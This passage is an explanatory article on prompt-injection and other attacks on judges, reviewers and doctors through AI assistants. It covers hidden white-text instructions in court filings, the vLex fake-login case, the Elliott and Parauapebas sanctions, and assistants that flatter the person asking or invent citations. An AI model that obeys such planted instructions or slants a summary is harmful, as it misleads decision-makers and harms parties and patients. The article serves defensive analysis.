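# Attacks on human judgement through AI assistants in courts and expert work

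## How AI comes between the evidence and the person who decides

Many professional decisions depend on more reading than one person has time for. A judge has the parties' filings and exhibits, a doctor has the patient's record, and a scientific journal reviewer has the manuscript and the literature behind it. People in these jobs now give part of that reading to an *assistant*, meaning an AI system, usually a large language model, that summarises, assesses, explains or advises for a person who decides. That person, the *decision-maker*, still answers for the outcome. But some of what the decision-maker knows about the case now comes through the assistant, so anyone who can influence the assistant may be able to influence the decision without approaching the decision-maker. An *attack on judgement* is a deliberate attempt to make a decision-maker reach a chosen conclusion by influencing what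 an assistant tells them.

### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word or part of a word, and by adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. When someone asks the finished model a question, it produces a likely next piece of text, adds it to what came before, and repeats this step until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more useful, but the model still produces them in the same way. The user's input is called the *prompt*. It can be just a question, but *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can also include background, instructions, examples and the earlier conversation.

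Generating text does not include checking whether it is true. A model trained on thousands of judgments has learned the form of a citation (two names, a volume, a page, a year) and can produce a perfectly formed one for a case that never existed. The surrounding prose reads as well as it would for a real case, so a reader can't identify the fake from the wording. In a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), one US federal judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The tool's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The clerk had already done the research herself, but someone using the tool to save time would not have.

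The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a trusted collection, such as a database of judgments, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This helps, but Calder and colleagues point out that the search can miss the right document and that the model can still make mistakes when the search finds it. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which the best specialised legal tool produced false content in 17% of queries, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model, gave inaccurate legal advice in 43%. Those products are old and the rates may well be lower today, but the tests show that adding a legal database reduces the problem without removing it.

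It matters more to an attacker that a language model cannot keep instructions strictly apart from data the way an ordinary database program can. When a judge uploads a brief and asks for a summary, the software joins the supplier's standing instructions, the judge's request and the brief into one sequence of text for the model to process. Developers train models to give the supplier's and the user's instructions priority over anything in a document, but this learned tendency sometimes fails, and the model may then follow a sentence in the brief that reads like an instruction. Engineers call this weakness prompt injection.

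### The route from document to decision

Whatever the profession, the path has the same stations:

source material → assistant → output with its explanation → decision-maker → decision

Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, uses AI at several stages of a case. He loads the filings into an AI tool, which returns a timeline of the case and a list of the parties' claims, work that would take his law clerks between half an hour and an hour. Before a hearing, he may ask the tool for questions to put to a lawyer or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the case.

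Suppose a warehouse worker sues for unpaid overtime. The employer asks the court to decide the case without a trial and files a thirty-page brief with four hundred pages of time sheets and emails. In a message on page 212, a supervisor tells staff to clock out before they clean up.

The software turns the uploaded files into text, including words that a person looking at the page would not notice. Text from a poor scan may be garbled or missing. If the bundle is too long for the tool, it may pass only selected passages to the model. The assistant then returns a two-page timeline with each side's claims. To reduce four hundred pages to two, it has to leave things out, and in this example it leaves out the supervisor's email. The judge can check a false statement in the summary against the files, but nothing in the summary shows that the email is missing, and it reads as complete without it.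 The assistant also supports its summary, perhaps with a few page references and a sentence on why the worker's claim looks weak.

The questions for the hearing are based on the timeline, so the email does not come up unless the worker's side raises it. Courts have a protection that many other settings lack, because the opposing side has a strong reason to point out what is missing. Heavy caseloads and litigants without lawyers weaken that protection. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a Stanford panel described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants appearing without a lawyer. If the worker misses the email too, the assistant drafts an order stating that the record holds no evidence the employer knew of the unpaid work. The judge sees that the draft agrees with the timeline and signs it, which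 turns the software's omission into a finding of fact by the court.

Judges differ over when to use the assistant. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who built AI into his team's workflow when he took over a civil court with a huge, repetitive caseload. He says the team checks everything. Another judge in the same article decides first, because he thinks discussing the merits with an AI would bias him. Deciding before the assistant writes a draft protects the decision from that draft, but not from a timeline the judge read earlier, unless he has also gone through the record himself, as Rodriguez says he does.

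### Three settings, and how common assistants have become

AI comes between the evidence and the person who decides in three kinds of work. In *legal reasoning*, assistants help with research, case summaries and draft rulings. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an arbitration service in which the AI leads and a human validates its output. *Expert discourse* covers peer review, the assessment of grant applications and expert reports, where specialists judge other specialists' work. Someone who submits a manuscript or grant application has a direct interest in the verdict, and usually no opponent reads the text alongside the reviewer. *Real-time guidance* is advice that reaches people while they act, such as a doctor with a patient in the room, when they have little time to check it. Calder and colleagues describe a hand-held aid that answers police officers' questions about policy on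 the spot. Answering these questions is one of 15 policing tasks that they expect forces could hand to language models within five years, and many of the 15 are already at the trial or proof-of-concept stage.

Surveys show that AI use in the law is growing fast, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. Jaitley and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 US federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. In response to a later question about tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using particular tools. Only 22% of the sampled judges responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI or comfortable talking about it.

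Of 110 judges, two said they used AI to make decisions and five said they used it to inform decisions. But 31.8% used it to review, search or analyse documents, and 30% used it for legal research. A judge who would never let AI decide a case may be willing to let it choose which pages she reads, and that choice comes first on the route above. Judges also reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and several did not know what their staff did.

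State courts look similar. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, 17% of 443 judges and court staff said their court was using generative AI. By August 2026, in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), about half of the judges and law clerks in a sample of 116 court professionals used AI for legal research, while just over 10% of all respondents said their court had built AI into its operations. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. The 2026 sample is also small, and the institute belongs to a company that sells legal AI. Still, the 2026 figures suggest that individuals have adopted AI ahead of their courts, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge who had lost a clerk to budget cuts now uses AI tools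 to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law.

AI use has gone further in Brazil. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, sent questionnaires to 1,041 judges, and 84% reported using AI. About two-thirds of the users had it summarise case files, and a similar share had it draft. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use, so a party will seldom know whether an assistant came between its evidence and the judge. Much of this use is official policy. CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 82 generative AI projects in the courts, for texts, summaries and drafts.

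Lawyers, who write much of what judges read, have adopted the tools at least as quickly. Use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). In Brazil, 76% of more than 1,800 lawyers, students and other legal professionals surveyed used AI daily or weekly, up from 55% a year earlier, according to Folhapress' *Quase 80% dos profissionais do direito usam IA com frequência, aponta levantamento* (2026). The organisers recruited respondents through their own digital channels, which probably favoured people who already liked such tools. Almost two-thirds of respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey also saw more filings written with AI by people representing themselves. In some cases, then, one language model writes the argument and another summarises it for the judge.

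### Who can interfere, and where

The party who writes the documents has the easiest access to the assistant. Courts have to take filings from people who want to win, and journals have to take submissions from people who want to publish. Without breaking into any system, a party can hide commands in a file, a risk that a CNJ technical note addresses for Brazilian courts, or write in whatever way the assistant tends to favour.

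A supplier or operator can interfere at a later stage, in the assistant itself. Whoever configures the assistant writes its standing instructions, chooses the collection it searches and decides how it ranks the results, so one change can affect many decision-makers at once. Wu reports that the start-up Learned Hand says its tool is in use in trial courts in ten US states and in the Michigan Supreme Court, and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. An intruder who got into such a system could affect as many people as the supplier could, and those people would be less likely to know who was responsible. Personal accounts add to the risk because an organisation cannot monitor accounts it does not know about. Correio Braziliense's *IA avança sem regras no direito* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents in the Brazilian survey of legal professionals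 said they used AI tools on personal accounts without their organisation's knowledge or consent.

The user can also bias the answer, because language models tend to agree with the person asking. Kieslich and colleagues list this tendency among the known causes of wrong answers from legal tools. An assistant asked why the worker's claim fails is likely to give reasons why it fails. A clerk who wants a particular result can exploit this and pass the answer to the judge as neutral research. A judge with a hunch can also mislead herself by asking a leading question and treating the reply as a second opinion.

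An attacker who influences an assistant may still fail to influence the decision. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk scores, the statistical tools that help US judges with bail and sentencing, and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often overrode them. This is evidence against the assumption that professionals do whatever a machine suggests, although other researchers have found that they tend to favour its suggestions, which is known as automation bias. But a risk score is a single number that a judge can compare with her own reading of the file. When an assistant summarises the file, the judge may read only the summary, so the finding on scores does not settle much about summaries.

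The same harm can occur without an attacker. Calder and colleagues describe a language model that adds a detail to a witness statement while tidying it up. The addition makes a weak case look stronger, and prosecutors charge someone they would not otherwise have charged. In a strong case, the defence may discover such an addition, so that the witness looks unreliable and the prosecution collapses. Milder versions have already occurred in courts. In 2025, two US judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors, according to a Reuters report relayed by the trade publication PYMNTS. A San Diego judge quoted by Saxena says that in March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, a check that would have been the same whether the parties had been careless or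 dishonest.

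## How an attack on judgement differs from an attack on a computer system

In December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* that a document could make Vincent, the legal-database company vLex's research assistant for lawyers, display a fake login page. The researchers hid a passage in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user uploaded the document and asked for its quotations, Vincent included the hidden passage. The passage contained web-page code, which the user's browser ran as if it came from vLex. The code covered the chat with a copy of the vLex login page and sent any password the user typed there to the attacker. The researchers reported no break-in to vLex's servers and no leak of data between customers, and vLex changed the product before they published.

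This attack targeted a computer system and used the assistant as the way in. Suppose the hidden passage had instead told Vincent to present a shaky precedent as settled law. The lawyer's account would be safe, but she might advise her client to fight a case that he ought to settle. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a July 2026 alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, lists both aims. Attackers can use prompt injection to take data or run unauthorised transactions, but also to produce misleading analysis or lead screening tools to incorrect conclusions.

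### What the attacker damages, and when the attack has worked

Security testers have traditionally looked for damage to resources such as data, accounts and machines. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that they also test whether an attacker can defeat a system's purpose, for example by changing what its operator sees, trusts or ignores. In the overtime case described earlier, every file is still in place, including the supervisor's email on page 212, and the damage is the judge's belief that no such email exists.

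Someone who slants a summary succeeds only if the decision-maker accepts it, whereas an intruder with a stolen password knows at once whether it works. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against decisions that people and AI make together, therefore calls an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful". *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) goes further and measures success by whether a person keeps trusting a wrong answer, even when the attacker has not altered any data, model or code.

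It is hard to tell from a single case whether an attack on judgement has worked. If the attacker gets a favourable ruling, neither he nor the court can tell whether he would have won anyway. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026), which deals with influence operations more generally, judges an attack by whether it measurably alters someone's judgement or actions, not by mere exposure to a message. Measuring that requires comparing decisions made with and without the attack, which researchers can do in an experiment, but a lawsuit usually happens only once.

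### Permission and the law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on hacking, rests largely on the idea that an intruder enters something he has no right to enter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that part of the statute depends on whether a person may enter a given area of a computer. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article by Khanna in the Cornell Policy Review, points out that someone who plants instructions in a document enters no area that is off limits to him. The instructions are in the attacker's own document, and the assistant has permission to read it. The point is even stronger in litigation, because the court expects the parties to send it documents.

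An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Both make a system do something its code normally restricts, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorised and illegal. The article adds that a person who tricks a model into generating forbidden content has obtained information from a protected computer, which is one element of the offence. That reasoning fits someone who extracts restricted material from a chatbot better than it fits a dishonest litigant, who obtains nothing from the computer because the slanted summary goes to the judge. Anyone who logged in to vLex with a stolen password would have a much weaker defence than that litigant.

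According to Ballard Spahr (2026), a federal executive order of June 2026 also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. But courts can punish a party to a case without relying on a hacking statute. Judges in Connecticut and Brazil have penalised people who hid instructions for AI tools in filings, although neither attempt worked.

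### Traces and repairs

Using a stolen password leaves records, such as a login at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar place. When an assistant misleads a judge, the access log shows an authorised user who uploaded a document and received an answer. Any surviving evidence is in the document and the answer. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that organisations keep enough information to spot an attack, possibly including everything the model received and produced. David C also expects attackers to need several tries and suggests looking for the failed ones. But a litigant may be able to rehearse at home on a commercial copy of the same assistant, and those tries would not appear in the court's logs.

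The two kinds of attack also differ in how fully they can be prevented. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a language model does not separate instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into using its privileges for them. He recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what the system can do when they do.

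That advice works well against a fake login page, because the page can't open if the software never runs code that appears in an answer, whatever the model has read. It protects a judge less, because the harmful action is writing a summary, which is what the court wants the assistant to do. The court also can't rely on documents being clean. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, reports that suppliers say they treat uploaded documents as untrusted but accept that no system can certify a document as completely free of injected instructions.

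### When influence becomes manipulation

Lawyers are supposed to try to change a judge's mind, so an account of attacks on judgement has to separate them from legitimate argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and "manipulation" for persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. On this view, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

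*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) notes that secrecy often goes with manipulation, but secrecy makes a poor definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses an influential proposal by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that manipulation is hidden influence. Nagging and guilt trips are counterexamples, since the victim can hardly fail to notice them. Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as trickery. Claudia Mills, for instance, says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account also covers misdirected attention, where someone dwells on what matters less to the choice at hand. A summary can misdirect attention in this way without a false sentence, by spending a page on the employer's overtime policy and leaving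 out the supervisor's email.

No definition of *manipulation* is generally accepted. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. For AI assistants, trickery and hidden influence matter more than nagging, so the term can mean influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, unlike open argument, which they can assess and answer.

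One-sided advocacy is a hard case for this definition. Suppose the employer's lawyer knows about the email on page 212 and writes a thirty-page brief without mentioning it. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion but withholds a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener into rejecting that conclusion. He calls this *rational manipulation*, provided the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. A judge has such a reason because she knows whom the lawyer represents. She can look for what the brief leaves out, and the worker's lawyer can supply it. The brief is therefore open advocacy, although the lawyer still may not lie.

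Now suppose that a clerk who favours the employer tells the assistant to leave the email out and gives the judge the result as a neutral summary. The missing fact is the same and every sentence is still true, but the judge no longer knows that she is reading one side's case. The clerk's method fails Breakey's proposed "sunlight test", which requires that a method be able to work with the listener's understanding and consent.

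The clerk who has the assistant drop the email on purpose has manipulated the judge, whereas an assistant that drops it by accident has only made an error. The clerk might reply that every summary leaves something out. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, make a similar argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man who uses the crush to push a rival off the train before a job interview has still done wrong.

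A party can also write openly for the AI assistant. Suppose a lawyer puts her best claim in a heading because the court's assistant gives headings extra weight. The judge and the opponent can both read the heading and respond to it. If it also helps human readers, the lawyer could explain her choice and lose nothing. If it works only on the assistant, it depends on the judge not knowing about the trick, since a judge who knew would correct for it. It seems fair to call that manipulation, but the two cases are hard to tell apart, and a lawyer could honestly believe she was only writing clearly.

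On Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also discusses, even someone with no stake in the outcome can manipulate. He holds that people manipulate when they influence someone without regard for whether their method shows that person any reasons. A supplier that adjusted its assistant's explanations until users accepted them, without checking whether the explanations were sound, might well be manipulating users on this view. It would not be attacking anyone's judgement, though, because it has not chosen a conclusion for them to reach.

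### A simple model of wrong decisions

A short formula shows how the stages of an attack combine:

Wrong decisions from attacks = N × q × m × (1 − c) × r

N is the number of cases, and q is the share of them that carry an attack. The chance that an attack changes the assistant's output is m, the chance that someone or something catches the change is c, and the chance that the decision-maker adopts an uncaught wrong output is r. Ordinary mistakes need fewer terms:

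Wrong decisions from ordinary errors = N × e × r

Here e is the assistant's error rate, counting only errors that would lead to a wrong decision if the decision-maker adopted them.

The following numbers are invented. A court system handles 10,000 cases, and 50 of them (0.5%) contain an attack. With m = 0.4, the attack changes the output in 20 of those cases. With c = 0.5, checks catch 10 of the changed outputs, and with r = 0.6, judges adopt 6 of the remaining 10. A test of the assistant alone would count 20 successful attacks, more than three times the 6 wrong decisions. An error rate of 5% would also produce 500 faulty outputs, of which judges would adopt 300.

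The comparison is rough, partly because the second formula has no term for checks. If checks caught half of the ordinary errors as well, the 300 would fall to 150. The value of r may also differ between the formulas, because an attacker can work on making the wrong answer believable. The factors also affect one another. For example, a blunt instruction may be more likely to change the output but also easier to catch. The value of q is the most uncertain, because nobody can count unnoticed attacks. With the other invented values unchanged, a quarter of all cases would have to contain an attack for attacks to cause as many wrong decisions as ordinary errors.

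Even so, the 6 decisions changed by attacks may matter more than the 300 changed by ordinary errors. Ordinary errors occur in whatever cases confuse the assistant. Many of those cases will be small, and unless the assistant has a consistent bias, the errors will help claimants in some and defendants in others. An attacker chooses the case and who wins it, and he has much more reason to risk a penalty over a patent or a large inheritance than over a parking fine. The 6 decisions do as much harm in total as the 300 if each does, on average, 50 times as much. An attacker who succeeds may also try again, and others may copy him, so q can rise after a successful attack.

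The factor r appears in both formulas. If judges adopted wrong outputs half as often, r would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, leaving 3 wrong decisions from attacks and 150 from ordinary errors. A filter that raised c from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut wrong decisions from attacks to 1.2 but leave the 300 from ordinary errors unchanged. A court with very valuable cases might still want the filter. Lowering r is not enough by itself, though, because a judge who rejected everything the assistant wrote would bring r to zero but get no help from the assistant. Judges need to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which takes time and independent evidence. For that reason, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* recommends that organisations test human review like any other security control rather than assume it works.

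### Whether this is only social engineering

Attacks on judgement through AI assistants are largely a familiar type of attack. Lawyers have slanted their arguments for as long as there have been courts, and security specialists use the term *social engineering* for tricking people into giving up information or access. *Towards Proactive Defense Against Cyber Cognitive Attacks* (2025) treats social engineering as a broader category that includes cognitive attacks, since both rely on human psychology. Even the Vincent attack ended with an old trick, a fake login page.

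A con artist who deceives one judge has to start again with the next, who has a different temperament and habits. But courts that use the same assistant share its weaknesses, so a passage that misleads the assistant in one court may also mislead it in others.

The opponent may also never learn that there was anything to answer. An ordinary brief goes to both the judge and the opponent, but a hidden instruction is meant only for the software. According to Jones Walker's analysis on Mondaq, the Connecticut judge compared this with an ex parte communication, a private approach to the court by one party. The opponent may not see a slanted summary either, if it appears only on the judge's screen.

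The attacker also borrows the assistant's authority. A judge discounts a claim in the employer's brief because she knows who paid for the brief, but she may have no reason to discount the same claim in the assistant's summary. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that people may find it difficult to resist a recommendation from a capable system, and that an attacker who shapes what they see may not need to defeat any technical control.

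The usual target may be the opposing solicitor rather than the judge. Smith thinks this solicitor is the person most likely to put a party's document through AI software, using it to summarise disclosed documents or build chronologies from witness statements and expert reports. Courts rely on her to point out what a summary has missed. If the same document has also misled her AI assistant, she may not know that anything is missing.

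## Instructions hidden in documents that the assistant reads

The fake login page in Vincent began with a *prompt injection*, text planted so that an AI system treats it as an instruction. A party to a lawsuit can carry out a much simpler attack by putting a single sentence in a document that someone else will give to an assistant.

### From white text to a slanted summary

A PDF or word-processor file stores a document's text along with its position, size and colour. A person sees the page drawn from this information, but most AI tools read the text without drawing the page. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, explains that these tools extract the text and treat its colour, size and position as secondary. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model as ordinary text. Anyone can reproduce this extraction by copying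 the whole page into a plain text editor, where hidden words become visible.

Suppose the employer's lawyer in the overtime case adds a sentence in white text to the last page of an exhibit, telling any AI system that reads the file to leave out evidence that managers knew about unpaid work. The exhibit looks normal on screen and on paper. The judge uploads it with the rest of the bundle and asks for a timeline. The software extracts the text and passes the lawyer's sentence to the model along with her request. Developers train models to disregard such commands, but if the model follows this one anyway, the judge receives a two-page timeline that omits the supervisor's email and doesn't mention the hidden sentence.

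The attempt may also fail, because the model may ignore the sentence or report it to the judge. Sagin writes that newer models increasingly resist simple injections, although researchers keep finding ways round their defences and no system is immune. An attacker usually doesn't know whether the court uses an AI tool, or which one, but adding a sentence takes almost no effort.

White type is the most familiar way to hide instructions, but text can also be placed outside the visible area, underneath an image or in the file's properties. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from a research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, adds picture captions, reference lists and the ends of long documents to the list of hiding places. A person could read text there but probably won't, which may be enough to hide it in a four-hundred-page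 bundle.

Hidden instructions can have subtle effects. Schlegel warns in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that they could bias a summary, skew a check on whether a filing meets the court's rules, or nudge a system that sorts cases by urgency. A judge may not notice that one case has moved up the queue, even if they would notice a draft ruling for the wrong side.

Hidden text can also work without containing a command. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, of which about 1% contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections contained no command, only invented skills, jobs and qualifications, or copied job descriptions. The equivalent in the overtime case would be an invisible line in a time sheet recording that the worker went home at five. A model trained to ignore commands in documents might still report that line as evidence, because it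 isn't a command.

The 1% figure is for job applicants, so it can't serve as an estimate for courts. Researchers have less evidence there, because only the few attempts that somebody noticed are known. Hidden text has also turned up in scientific manuscripts, and Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* cites a count of 17.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. After the court's chief clerk denied one of his motions, Elliott hid text in further filings, including one that Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates to 26 July 2026. In the hidden text, he told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and to treat the clerk's denial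 as an error to correct in his favour. The law firm Alston & Bird reads this as an attempt to make the court's tools accept arguments the court had already rejected.

Elliott was caught because someone noticed unusual white space on the page, though accounts differ on who it was. Bush and Gray (2026) write in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed it while reviewing the case file in print. Search Engine Journal gives both that version and another, in which a member of the court's staff saw that the pleadings had more white space than Elliott's earlier ones. 404 Media gives the type size as three points, while the decision refers only to tiny type.

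On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. On the morning of the hearing, 4 August, he again filed papers with hidden content, including a greeting in which he hoped nobody could see it and a link to a SpongeBob video. Berman, in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's account of Elliott's defence, which the judge did not believe. Elliott said that some of his motions had come back with the single word "DENIED", so he had audited the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen to find out whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had pasted part of the instructions into a second document by mistake and that the later messages were a joke.

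Spader's decision of 6 August appears to be the first to punish a prompt injection aimed at an American court, according to Bush and Gray. He had no rule written for such conduct. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI, but it was meant to address fabricated citations and requires people to verify what an AI tool produces, whereas Elliott had corrupted what went into the tool. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. Bush and Gray add that he found the conduct incompatible with the certificate of good faith that accompanies a filing.

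Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, starting from the premise that everyone who receives a filing sees what the filer wrote. The parallel is not exact because, as Spader observed, the court was also unaware of the hidden text. That is arguably worse than a private telephone call to a judge, which the judge knows about and can disclose.

Spader also wrote that Elliott had been free to address the court's or the opponent's AI in plain, visible words. Hiding the instruction was evidence of his purpose. This reasoning does not rule out open requests to an AI system, which are now a practical problem in contracts.

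The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. Spader punished the attempt anyway: "The wrong lies in the attempt". This makes practical sense because a court can rarely tell whether such an attack changed a ruling. If it punished only successful attacks, litigants could keep trying at almost no risk.

The sanction was mild. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and he let Elliott continue his case and use AI to prepare filings as long as he verifies the results. Paper filing also happens to defend against hidden text, because white letters don't show on white paper. If the court scans his filings, the scans can contain only what a person could have seen.

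### The Parauapebas case

Spader cited a Brazilian prompt-injection decision in support, after translating it with Google's Gemini. Sagin identifies a May 2026 judgment from the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. He dates it 12 May, while Alcântara (2026) gives 13 May. In the case, number 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130, a man who drove machines and tractors on a farm claimed overtime and other payments from his employer, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. The employer never filed a defence, and the worker won part of his claim.

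His two lawyers had put a sentence in white capital letters into the document that opened the case. They used it to instruct any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

The court used Galileu, a generative AI system that helps labour judges and their staff analyse filings and draft texts. A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed it, and the national council for the labour courts adopted it nationwide, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. The court says that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Staff then changed the font colour to reveal the sentence, and the judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, decided after a human check.

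In Sagin's account, the judge made the discovery after noticing formal anomalies in the document. Sagin also doubts the general claim that Brazilian court systems filter out hidden text, because the protections they publicly document are mostly human review, activity logs and supervision. The court's statement is still decent evidence that Galileu caught this injection, but a command in capital letters that begins by addressing artificial intelligence is about the easiest kind to detect.

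The judge thought the hidden sentence could affect an assistant used by either the employer's lawyers or the court, producing a feeble defence in the first case and a compromised draft judgment in the second. The lawyers who hid it denied any intention to manipulate judicial decisions. They said they had aimed at the defence document, which lawyers write, and had wanted to "protect the client from AI itself", according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. The wording supports their account of the target, because contesting a claim is the defendant's job and a judge has no reason to ask an assistant to do it. But it is a weak excuse. On their own account they tried to weaken the other side's case without its knowledge, and a court that relies on two opposing parties needs both of them to argue properly. They also couldn't be sure that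 a command addressed to artificial intelligence in general would affect only the opponent's assistant.

The hidden sentence had not harmed the employer, because no defence was ever filed. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document and required no proof of harm. He fined them 10% of the sum in dispute, about R$84,250, which they must pay jointly to the federal government. The law allows up to twice that amount. Brazilian procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, to protect their independence. The judge did not apply that rule because, he reasoned, sabotaging the court's tools is not part of representing a client. He did not penalise the worker, who had not written the document and lacked the training to judge it.

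The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days and opened disciplinary proceedings. One said she was a former partner of the other, practised in different fields and had not had access to the file before the judgment. Both said they would appeal and that they trusted a higher court to reverse the decision. No ruling on an appeal seems to have become public by early October 2026.

Other Brazilian judges have since dealt with similar conduct. In June, an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on a lawyer in a case with signs of AI manipulation (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). On 1 October, Maia reported that the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a defence lawyer R$5,000 (*Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). Some courts, including Acre's, have also begun to share protocols against hidden prompts (CIJAC, *Adesão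 à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

Brazil may also be able to find some of the attempts that nobody noticed at the time. Sagin notes that Codex, the national database of court records, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023. Searching them for sentences addressed to AI systems would find many of the crude attempts. It would not find invented facts, which look like any other text once the font colour is removed.

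### When a doctor's assistant reads the file

Medical AI assistants also read text that outsiders wrote. A patient's record contains letters from other clinics and messages from the patient, and an assistant that searches the web may read pages that anyone could have published.

Suppose a man who wants a strong painkiller brings his new doctor a letter from a previous clinic, to which he has added, in invisible text, a claim that he took the drug for two years without trouble. The doctor asks the assistant to summarize his history, and the assistant includes the claim in its summary. Or suppose the seller of a supplement hides an instruction on a web page telling any AI system to recommend the product to people with high blood pressure. A patient who has done nothing dishonest could then be harmed.

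Unlike a judge reading papers, a doctor can examine the patient, ask him about the drug or telephone the old clinic, and a pharmacist may query the prescription. This gives some protection, but no one treating the patient has an opposing party's motive to search the file for tricks, and the patient may take the first dose before anyone checks. Some drug reactions are also permanent, whereas an appeal court can reverse a judgment based on a false summary.

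### Why automatic detectors struggle with contracts

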